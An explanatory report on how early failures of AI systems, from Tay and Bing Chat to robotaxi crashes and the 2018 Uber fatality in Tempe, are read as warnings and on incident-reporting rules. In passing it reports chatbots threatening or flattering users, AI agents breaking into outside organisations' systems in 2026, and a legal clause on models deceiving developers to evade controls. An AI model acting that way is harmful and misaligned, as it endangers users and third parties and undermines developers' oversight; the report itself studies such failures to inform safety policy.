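# How early failures of deployed AI systems are read as warnings, and what reforms follow

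## What counts as an early failure and as a warning

An early failure is one that happens while a technology is new in public use and the rules for it are unsettled. Artificial intelligence has produced many since 2016. Chatbots have abused or misled their users, cars driven by software have hit pedestrians, and in 2026 AI agents (programs that use a language model to take actions on a computer independently) broke into other organisations' systems. Each time, regulators, companies and the public had to interpret the event with little experience, and their interpretations shaped the reform that followed.

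"Early" refers to the stage of the technology, not the date. Chatbots go back to the 1960s, but a chatbot that large numbers of teenagers confide in is a product of the 2020s. A single failure at this stage is hard to interpret, partly because there has been little exposure, meaning use over which to count failures, such as miles driven or conversations held. With so little exposure, nobody can tell whether one crash was bad luck or reflects the normal rate. Tests before release only partly fill this gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that real use can produce failures that nobody anticipated in controlled tests. The interpretation of an early failure can also last. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of cases from nuclear power to medical research by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, holds that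 the policies adopted after such events matter to an industry for decades.

### From failure to reform

A failure that leads to change usually does so in stages: the failure, a report of it, a finding of cause, a judgement about what it foretells, a reform, and a result. Reform here means any change in product, company practice, regulation or law made in response to the failure. The order can vary, since a company can alter a chatbot within hours, before anyone has found the cause. A failure that nobody reports leads to no reform. Investigators write down their findings of cause, but the judgement about what the failure foretells often goes unstated, and readers have to infer it from the reform.

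People tend to read an early failure in one of three ways. They may see an isolated fault, which calls for a patch, or an organisational failure, which calls for a change of management or oversight. Or they may see a sign of a wider hazard, which calls for a limit on the technology itself, whoever runs it.

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. A few weeks later, a customer tells it that he has missed two doses of his blood thinner. The chatbot advises him to take his normal dose. He objects twice that this cannot be right, and the chatbot then agrees that he should take all three tablets at once. That evening, he mentions the plan to the pharmacist who hands him his refill. She stops him, and he posts his conversation with the chatbot online.

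- **Isolated fault.** The chain's engineers find that the leaflet for this drug was missing from the chatbot's reference material. They add it and the matter is closed.
- **Organisational failure.** Internal records show that the chain launched the chatbot before its own pharmacists had finished testing it, and that reading complaints was nobody's job. The chain, or a regulator, now requires a pharmacist's approval before each release.
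- **Wider hazard.** The chatbot yielded because its training rewarded answers that users liked, so it would yield to a stubborn customer about other drugs too, and so would similar chatbots elsewhere. The regulator forbids chatbots to give dosing advice unless a pharmacist checks it.

These explanations can all be true at once, which is why arguments about them go on so long, but they predict different things. If the missing leaflet was the only cause, the chatbot should hold firm about every drug whose leaflet it has. If management was the cause, the chain's other products should show similar lapses, and a better-run competitor with the same model should do better. If the cause is how such chatbots learn, testers should be able to reproduce the failure at the competitor's pharmacy too. Anyone with access to the chatbots can test them, but the evidence about management is in the company's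 files.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) separates an agent's immediate error from the design choices behind it and from the context in which it worked, such as the tools it had available. The error arises from the design and the context, so a patch that corrects only the error can leave its sources in place. A response can also be too broad. Banning all pharmacy chatbots because of one missing leaflet would deprive many people of useful advice, and would do nothing about a chain that skips its own tests.

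### Incidents and near misses

Whether the pharmacy case counts as an "AI incident" depends on the definition. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported failures, includes it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. A system is implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury, as the pharmacist did here. If the chatbot's own safety filter had blocked the bad advice, the event would usually fall outside the definition, because the filter is part of the system.

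The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation whose definitions many governments borrow, defines an incident differently. Its paper *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for events that cause actual harm and calls those with only potential harm "hazards". By that definition, the pharmacy case is a hazard and becomes an incident only if the customer takes the tablets and bleeds.

Laws mostly use the narrower definition. Sidhu and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as basing its category of "serious incident" on harm that has occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, is a partial exception. Most of its "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or other harm, but one requires only that a model deceive its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic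 risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Until someone settles these questions, totals from different sources are not comparable.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a safety-engineering method to AI, counts as a "near miss" any unplanned and unacceptable event that caused no loss but could have done so under other conditions. This is broader than the database's "near harm" because it can include some cases in which the system's own filter caught the error. The broad usage is better for studying warnings. It counts both actual and near harm as AI incidents, and it defines a near miss as an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A definition restricted to actual harm would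 exclude the events that people could learn from with the least harm.

### Warning signs, warning shots and fire alarms

"Incident" and "near miss" describe what happened, while other terms describe how an event affected people's beliefs. People use these other terms inconsistently, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Most of them come from writers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

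EA Forum's *Warning shot*, which AI Impacts quotes, defines a warning sign as any event that increases concern about some category of existential risk, whether or not the event was itself a catastrophe. The page counts even an exceptionally persuasive book as a warning sign. It defines a warning shot more narrowly, as a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by making people worry about later catastrophes. A fire alarm is an event that creates common knowledge that action is due. Each person sees the danger and knows that others see it too, and so no longer fears looking foolish by acting. Political scientists use a fourth term, focusing event, for a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. It can be unrelated to human survival, as a bridge collapse is.

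Most people use "warning shot" to mean a failure that does limited harm, or none, and that people take as evidence that worse could follow. This definition fits the cases better than a stricter one that requires a global catastrophe. AI has not yet caused such a catastrophe, so the stricter definition is no help with robotaxis or pharmacy chatbots. The defect of the looser definition is that a failure counts as a warning shot only if people take it as one.

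### Is "warning shot" circular?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same event can equally pass for a minor bug if nothing bad happened, and people will call it a disaster if something did. So when people who doubt that AI is dangerous say, as they often do, that they will take the danger seriously after a warning shot, they haven't said what evidence would convince them. Gwern wrote this about Bing Chat, the Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users, and reports that the executive in charge treated the behaviour as easy to patch. He adds that a failed attempt by a weak system will look clumsy, even endearing, and that each harmless repetition makes the next one easier to ignore. Similarly, some people took near misses in the Cold War as proof of how close the world came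 to nuclear war, while others took them as proof that the danger was overblown, since no war followed.

The objection is sound against any definition that depends on the audience's response. Such a definition also wrongly counts events that moved people for poor reasons. The cases AI Impacts collected include mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which both preceded a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified organisms. A definition based on response would count both as strong warnings about these organisms, although AI Impacts rates their relevance to the issue as low.

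Whether an event was a warning should be judged separately from whether anyone heeded it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay in favour of halting the development of more advanced general AI, similarly distinguishes whether a warning shot occurred from whether it led to effective action. Judging the event itself still requires a test that people can apply before the response is known.

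Aviation has one. Airlines and their regulators need to rank thousands of events in which nobody was hurt, and ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations' aviation agency, describes a method with two questions:

1. If this event had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been? (The most credible, which may be milder than the worst imaginable.)
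2. How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that outcome?

The answers place an event on a four-by-four grid, with scores that rise steeply from 1 for a benign event to 2,500. Neither public alarm nor how the event happened to turn out affects the score. European Union law uses the same idea. Under the scheme in EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, the severity of an occurrence depends on the most likely type of accident it could have become and the number of people that accident could have killed.

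In the pharmacy case, the most credible outcome is a serious bleed, possibly a death. The only remaining barrier was weak, because it depended on the customer happening to mention his plan to a pharmacist, so the event ranks high even though no one was hurt. If the website held every dosing answer until a pharmacist approved it, the event would rank low even if the chatbot wrote the same bad advice.

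This measures how close one event came to disaster, and ICAO says it leaves out the risk from all similar events. To tell a wider hazard from an isolated fault, one must also ask how many other systems in use share the cause. For the chatbot, that means repeating the test with the same stubborn customer on other drugs and on other companies' products. An event is a warning if it could credibly have led to grave harm, the barriers against that harm were weak, and other systems share the cause, whether or not the press reports it.

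ICAO states that the method was meant only for aviation. It needs a worked-out model of the barriers, and it assumes that accidents unfold as a chain, which many safety researchers reject. Aviation also has a long record of accidents that shows which outcomes are credible. With AI, people who disagree about the danger will disagree about the answer to the first question, so some of the circularity Gwern describes remains. But they must commit to a particular outcome and particular barriers, which others can check.

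Bing Chat shows why it is useful to write down the barriers. Its threats would have scored low because the chatbot had no means of carrying them out. Once a developer adds a missing ability, that barrier is gone and the old score no longer holds.

### Cars, chatbots and the agencies involved

The cases involve two sorts of driving system. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes, but a human must supervise throughout. Robotaxis use an automated driving system, which does all the driving within set conditions, such as on mapped streets in one city. A robotaxi has no driver to blame for a crash, but after a crash with driver assistance, much of the argument is about whether the driver was watching and whether the maker did enough to keep her watching.

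A chatbot's behaviour comes mainly from its training and its system prompt. In training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and the developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Training produces general habits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or safety. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation to define the chatbot's role and limits. The company can rewrite these instructions in minutes, while retraining takes longer and may change other behaviour unintentionally.

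Several bodies oversee car safety in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards but does not approve models before sale. It investigates defects and can seek a recall, which is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect, together with a remedy that may be a software update. If NHTSA doubts that a remedy was adequate, it can open a recall query. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. States decide whether automated vehicles may use their roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deployment and can suspend them, while the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the vehicles may carry passengers.

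These powers match the three readings fairly well. A recall suits a fault that can be fixed, the NTSB can criticise management and regulators, and a permit agency can restrict the technology or take it off the road. No federal agency has a comparable power to recall chatbots, so the company usually fixes them on its own unless a court or legislature intervenes.

### The cases

| Date | System | What happened |
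|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Tay | Microsoft's chatbot posts racist messages on Twitter within a day of its launch |
| March 2018 | Uber test car | An automated test vehicle kills a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona |
| February 2023 | Bing Chat | Microsoft's chatbot insults and threatens users |
| October 2023 | Cruise | A robotaxi drags a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car hits her |
| December 2023 | Tesla Autopilot | Tesla recalls about two million cars over weak checks on driver attention |
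| February 2024 | Waymo | Waymo recalls its software after two robotaxis hit the same towed truck |
| February 2024 | Character.AI | A 14-year-old user of a companion chatbot in Florida dies by suicide |
| April 2025 | GPT-4o | OpenAI withdraws an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users |
| April 2025 | ChatGPT | A 16-year-old user in California dies by suicide |
| July 2025 | Grok | xAI's chatbot praises Hitler in posts on X |
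| December 2025 | Waymo | Waymo recalls its software after robotaxis pass stopped school buses |
| 2026 | AI agents | Agents break into the computer systems of outside organisations |

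## How failures become known to regulators and the public

Outsiders could watch some of these failures as they happened. Tay and Grok posted abuse on a social network, and Bing Chat users published screenshots of its threats. But companion chatbots fail in private conversations, and the messages between Character.AI's chatbot and the 14-year-old in Florida became widely known only when his mother sued, about eight months after he died. How a failure comes to light also limits what anyone can learn from it. A screenshot shows a chatbot's words but not the reason for them, and a crash report doesn't include the miles that the same cars drove safely.

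### Press reports and the databases built on them

Journalists supply most of the public record of AI failures. They find cases that companies would rather not discuss, but they favour surprising and controversial ones, so they may never report on a screening program that scores thousands of job applicants slightly too low.

The AI Incident Database has this bias too, because it consists almost entirely of press reports. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and editors review the submissions and group those about the same event. The founders modeled the database on aviation, where specialist investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents for the whole industry to study. The database has no investigators, and critics object that news stories rarely contain enough technical detail to help a developer avoid the same mistake.

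Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept that criticism and use the archive to study how people respond to failures. They downloaded it in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and sorted all the incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. Then they read the reports on 48 incidents for which the editors had tagged at least one report as a "response", meaning an official public acknowledgement by the system's developer or user. Finally, they compared similar incidents that did and did not draw a response.

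Of the 163 reports that the editors had tagged as responses, about 97% failed the database's own definition, and only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. (The paper gives the total as 64 in one place, but 163 fits its 97%.) Many of the others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Some quoted a company that had answered a journalist's question, often by blaming someone else. For example, when a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could adjust it themselves. The five official statements included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a report by the maker of a security robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre, and Google's statement on its Gemini chatbot, which had generated images of racially diverse Nazis. The companies promised to learn and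 improve, but according to Richards and colleagues they disclosed nothing about what they had learned or what they would do differently.

In the archive, companies did not answer for failures more often when the product was known to be their own. Incidents in which the same organisation had built and deployed the system made up almost 45% of the archive but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Those in which nobody knew who had built or deployed the system made up 9.4% of the archive and 29% of the incidents with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people other than the culprits. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a high school in New Jersey, parents organised, the police investigated and politicians called for new laws. The victim's standing may also affect the response. Microsoft answered the public outcry over Tay with a blog post,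 but when another of its products harmed an organisation, it opened a formal investigation within a month.

These percentages describe the archive, not AI failures in general. Nearly all its sources are in English, and a few prolific contributors supplied hundreds of reports each. One contributor told the researchers that they stop looking for articles on an incident when new ones add nothing or when they run out of time. A tagged response is also a poor measure of accountability, since a recall or a court settlement can hold a company to account without any press statement. Still, the finding is good evidence that publicity and a known culprit are not always enough to produce an explanation. Adding a second archive, the OECD's incident monitor, would not remove the bias, because according to Sidhu and colleagues it also works by scanning the news.

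### What companies find and choose to disclose

AI companies can see far more of their products' failures than reporters can. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring. Automatic filters screen conversations as they happen, slower programs re-examine flagged conversations, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for patterns that both missed. This monitoring still has large gaps. In one study they cite of cloud AI services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

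A company that detects a failure can usually decide whether to tell anyone. Its disclosures are the only source for some failures, such as one that staff catch in a log before any customer notices, and the company can explain the cause with more authority than any outsider can. But its disclosures are also the easiest source to edit. In its first written report to NHTSA on the October 2023 crash, Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, although it had a legal duty to report. Where no such duty exists, the public may not learn that a failure occurred.

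### Compulsory crash reports

NHTSA learned of crashes involving automation late and inconsistently until its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required named manufacturers and operators to report them. The order covers crashes in which a driver assistance or automated driving system was in use at the time or within the 30 seconds before. That window prevents a company from leaving out a crash on the grounds that the automation handed control back to the driver just before impact.

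Originally, a company had one calendar day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, required a tow truck or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. Companies reported other crashes of automated driving systems monthly. The one-day period began when the company received notice from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it had not verified the facts. A company that failed to report could be fined up to $22,992 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $115 million for a related series of violations.

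NHTSA makes most of the crash information public, but it removes personal details and lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Outsiders would most need these items to judge the cause. Without them, a reader may learn that a car hit a cyclist at a junction in March but not what the car was doing at the time.

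NHTSA has since relaxed the order. A 2023 amendment, which Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, summarise for the industry, gave companies five days for less serious crashes. The third amendment, in force since June 2025, abolished the one-day deadline altogether:

- Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes and report the rest monthly.
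- A crash that ends with a tow truck, but meets none of the other criteria for a serious crash, is reportable only if an automated driving system was in use. For driver assistance it no longer counts.
- A minor crash of an automated vehicle needs no report if the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, unless the vehicle struck something or was the only one involved.
- Where several companies know of the same crash, generally only one has to report it.

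Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and lobbies for buyers, welcomed the 2025 decision to keep the order but objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did little about companies that under-report.

In *NHTSA's Agency Information Collection Activities (2026)*, a May 2026 notice, the agency asked for three more years of reporting under the 2025 terms and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. It rejected requests to add near misses, miles driven and independent checks of the reports. It argued that outside checks would delay information that is most useful while the evidence is fresh, and that it can always investigate further.

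The refusal to collect reports of near misses matters more for robotaxis than for ordinary cars, because some of robotaxis' worst failures involve no collision. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child produces no crash report. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and rescue crews, including by blocking ambulances and driving into active emergency scenes. The agency has to find such patterns through complaints, news stories and other sources besides crash reports.

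### Why crash counts are not crash rates

The order produces thousands of reports, but they are not enough to compare companies' crash rates because the order does not require companies to report miles driven or the number of vehicles. Suppose one company has 40 crashes over 20 million miles and another has 10 over one million. The first has four times as many crashes but only a fifth of the crash rate. A reader of the order's data would see only the crash counts and would have to find the mileage elsewhere.

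Companies also differ in how many of their cars' crashes they learn about. Robotaxis carry many sensors and belong to fleets, so their operators usually learn of a crash at once and in detail. Driver assistance is mostly in private cars, some of which send little or no data to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than a rival simply because it knows about more of them. Ranking companies by raw crash counts would therefore penalise those that monitor their cars best.

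Comparisons over time have similar problems. Some companies used to label driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and two companies could report the same crash. The 2025 amendment changed which crashes companies must report, so a fall in the total after June 2025 could reflect safer cars, narrower reporting criteria or both. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It works well enough as an early warning, since a single report can be reason to open an investigation even if nobody knows the crash rate.

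### New duties on AI developers

Until recently, no rule like the crash order covered chatbots and AI agents. California, New York and the European Union have now written reporting requirements for their developers, with very different triggers and deadlines. Sidhu and colleagues set out the definitions and several of the deadlines. The remaining terms come from the laws, the European code of practice and, for New York's deadline and who receives its reports, Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement of the act.

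| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority | Individual reports exempt from public-records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
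| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by that office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incident" involving a high-risk system | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | National market surveillance authority | No general duty to publish | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
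| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Serious incident involving a model that poses systemic risk | 2 to 15 days by type of harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish | Signing is voluntary; the legal duty behind the code has applied since August 2025 |

A "frontier model" is, roughly, one trained with more computing power than nearly all others. "High-risk" systems are those the EU lists for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. Their later dates come from an amending law that took effect in July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a legal bulletin of April 2026, gives New York's date. In October 2026, the White House also demanded immediate reports.

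The American triggers fit the chatbot failures poorly. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It also covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by a loss of control over the model. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to kill himself does not clearly meet any of these conditions. The agent break-ins of 2026 are not known to have injured anyone, so they would probably count only under the clause on models that deceive their developers.

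The European definition is wider in one respect, because it includes a single death to which an AI system contributed indirectly. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot is not normally one. A death linked to ChatGPT would more likely be reported under the rules for general-purpose models, which place the duty on the developer of the underlying model. A small company that builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model may have no duty to report.

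### What the recorded incidents reveal about these duties

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used a program to search reports of AI failures for keywords that suggested compliance with the EU AI Act, European data-protection law and a voluntary framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. They selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They did not examine SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

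The researchers found no sign of a formal report to an authority for 82.9% of the incidents serious enough to fall under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. For 77.1% of all 480 incidents, they found no sign of the continuing monitoring that the act requires of high-risk systems after release. Data-protection law was relevant to 219 incidents, but the public record contained too little information to classify 92.2% of them.

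These figures show roughly how often incidents were of a kind the European duties cover, and how rarely the public could have checked whether the company complied. They don't measure how often companies broke the law, because many of the incidents happened before the duties existed, and a company may have filed a confidential report that no journalist mentioned.

Mumtaz and colleagues give most weight to the difference between incidents detected by companies' own monitoring and those brought to light by journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits. Companies' monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. The program rated 87.5% of those 24 as at least partly compliant with the EU monitoring rule, against 5.3% of the rest. But it judged compliance partly by how the incident was detected, so much of the gap follows from the scoring method. An archive of news stories would also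 be expected to contain few internal detections, because reporters are unlikely to cover a fault that a company catches early and fixes.

One study of an archive of AI incidents found, as a secondary result, that reports on 57.5% of the incidents mentioned some form of recall, suspension or withdrawal, usually after harm and under outside pressure. Richards and colleagues found almost no official explanations in the same archive. The samples differ and keyword searches are crude, but together the two studies suggest that companies withdraw a faulty product much more readily than they explain what went wrong. A reporting duty could supply the missing explanations if it required companies to state a cause. Under the European Commission's template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, companies first report only what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the root cause in a final report.

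### How much companies should have to report

Some researchers want much wider reporting duties. Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University, whose work Sidhu and colleagues discuss, argue that reporting should be mandatory for every AI incident, however minor, and for near misses. Others add that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total, and a regulator that receives reports only of deaths will miss them.

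In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compare eleven reporting systems, mostly in medicine, transport and computer security. They recommend that governments begin by requiring reports of a short list of severe events and accept voluntary reports of everything else, from users as well as companies. Broad or vague criteria, they argue, lead cautious companies to report everything, which makes the important reports hard to find. Under purely voluntary systems, people report too little even when the law protects them. The agency can add events to the compulsory list as it learns to handle them.

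Reporting places a small burden on companies. NHTSA expects some 110 companies to file about 9,600 reports and updates a year, at two hours each. The total is 19,208 hours, or about ten people working full time for the entire industry. The 2025 amendment reduced the estimate from 31,319 hours, but even that was a small burden. The time it takes to read the reports is a better argument for limiting them. NHTSA says that after thousands of reports, it has found minor collisions less likely to yield anything it can act on. The agency is defending its own rule, but it has seen more of these reports than anyone else.

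Chatbots would generate far more reports than cars. A car crash is a single physical event, while a chatbot may give slightly dangerous advice in thousands of conversations a day. Requiring companies to report every near miss would be unworkable unless the rule grouped near misses by cause. A narrower rule could require a report when a company discovers that the same dangerous behaviour recurs across many users, even if it knows of no injury. Unlike a rule based on deaths, this would have covered GPT-4o's flattery of users even if no one had died.

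Liability is harder to deal with than paperwork, because a frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it. Aviation's voluntary system, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, addresses this by publishing reports only in anonymous form and protecting those who file them from certain penalties. Gailmard and colleagues list such protections among the features a reporting system for AI should have. But readers of anonymous reports cannot tell whether one company's product keeps failing. Confidential reports are therefore better suited to near misses, where candour matters more than identifying the company. For deaths and serious injuries, the public needs to know which company was involved, information that NHTSA's order makes public for crashes.

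## How investigators assign cause: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Regulators can learn from a crash report that a failure happened, but finding out why takes an investigation. Few AI failures have been investigated as thoroughly as the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. It was the first time such a test vehicle had killed a pedestrian. The NTSB spent 20 months on the case. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report, reconstructs the crash to fractions of a second using the car's sensor data and videos, which Uber handed over.

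### The last six seconds

The car was traveling at 44 mph in a 45 mph zone when its radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before impact. Hard braking would have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds. The software didn't brake because it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

The software sorted each object into a class (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other"), then predicted its path from its class and earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane, and an "other" object to stay where it was. As Herzberg crossed the road, the software kept changing her class and discarding the positions that showed she was moving sideways.

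| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
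| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around her |

Even classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency and, as Uber had designed it to do, held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert her when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. It no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before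 impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The delay probably mattered less than the late recognition, though it is the easiest of these faults to condemn. Uber also limited how quickly the software could increase braking, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate, the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum allowed braking of 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2 seconds. A rough calculation from these limits suggests that without the delay the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

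The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, might have saved Herzberg. Uber had it switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran the same model of car at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

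### The operator and her employer

The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. A television show had been streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its log contains no input from that time. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the show while she checked work messages.

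The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief had said that it would have been hard for anyone to avoid, and the police had released dashcam footage in which Herzberg emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour of night found it considerably brighter than it looks in the video.

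The inquiry looked beyond the employee's conduct to Uber's own decisions, which had left her as the last safeguard. The company had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on the software's behaviour. In autumn 2017, Uber installed a tablet to simplify note-taking and assigned both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

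Uber also had evidence that its safeguards were weak. A camera filmed every operator, but supervisors seldom watched the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance the previous quarter. Uber's operators regularly met jaywalkers, and the company trained them for this while testing software that did not anticipate jaywalking.

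The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as its safety manager. The unit applied its drug-testing policy so loosely that nobody tested the operator even after the crash.

The NTSB attributed these lapses to an inadequate "safety culture", meaning the values, attitudes and competence that reflect how an organisation approaches safety. The term is easy to apply in hindsight, since almost any company looks careless after a death. The NTSB's use of it is more convincing than most because it is based on practices that outsiders can check: whether someone is responsible for assessing risk, whether supervisors watch the videos, and whether managers enforce their own rules.

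### The order of causes

The NTSB's formal finding lists the causes in this order:

1. The probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.
2. Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all a consequence of its safety culture.
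3. Two further factors contributed: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing sufficiently.

Automation complacency is the tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails. Researchers have found it in aviation, air traffic control and simulated industrial plants, and the NTSB had already identified overreliance on automation in crashes of Tesla cars. The better the automation works, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a failure. The NTSB writes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation and calls the operator's long distraction "a typical effect" of complacency. The NTSB therefore attributed the crash mainly to behavior that, by its own analysis, was predictable.

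In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human supervisor of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The supervisor can take the moral and legal blame for a failure she had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447. By this argument, the NTSB's finding misplaces the blame, because Uber designed a job that people do badly, removed the colleague and the braking system that could have compensated, and relied on the operator to handle emergencies.

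The NTSB has a reasonable defence. By regulation, its findings do not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and this one deliberately broke a rule she knew by watching television at the wheel. The full report spends far more space on Uber than on her, and none of the recommendations that followed was directed at individual operators. At least some readers understood it this way. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* (2019) told safety professionals that most of the blame went to Uber.

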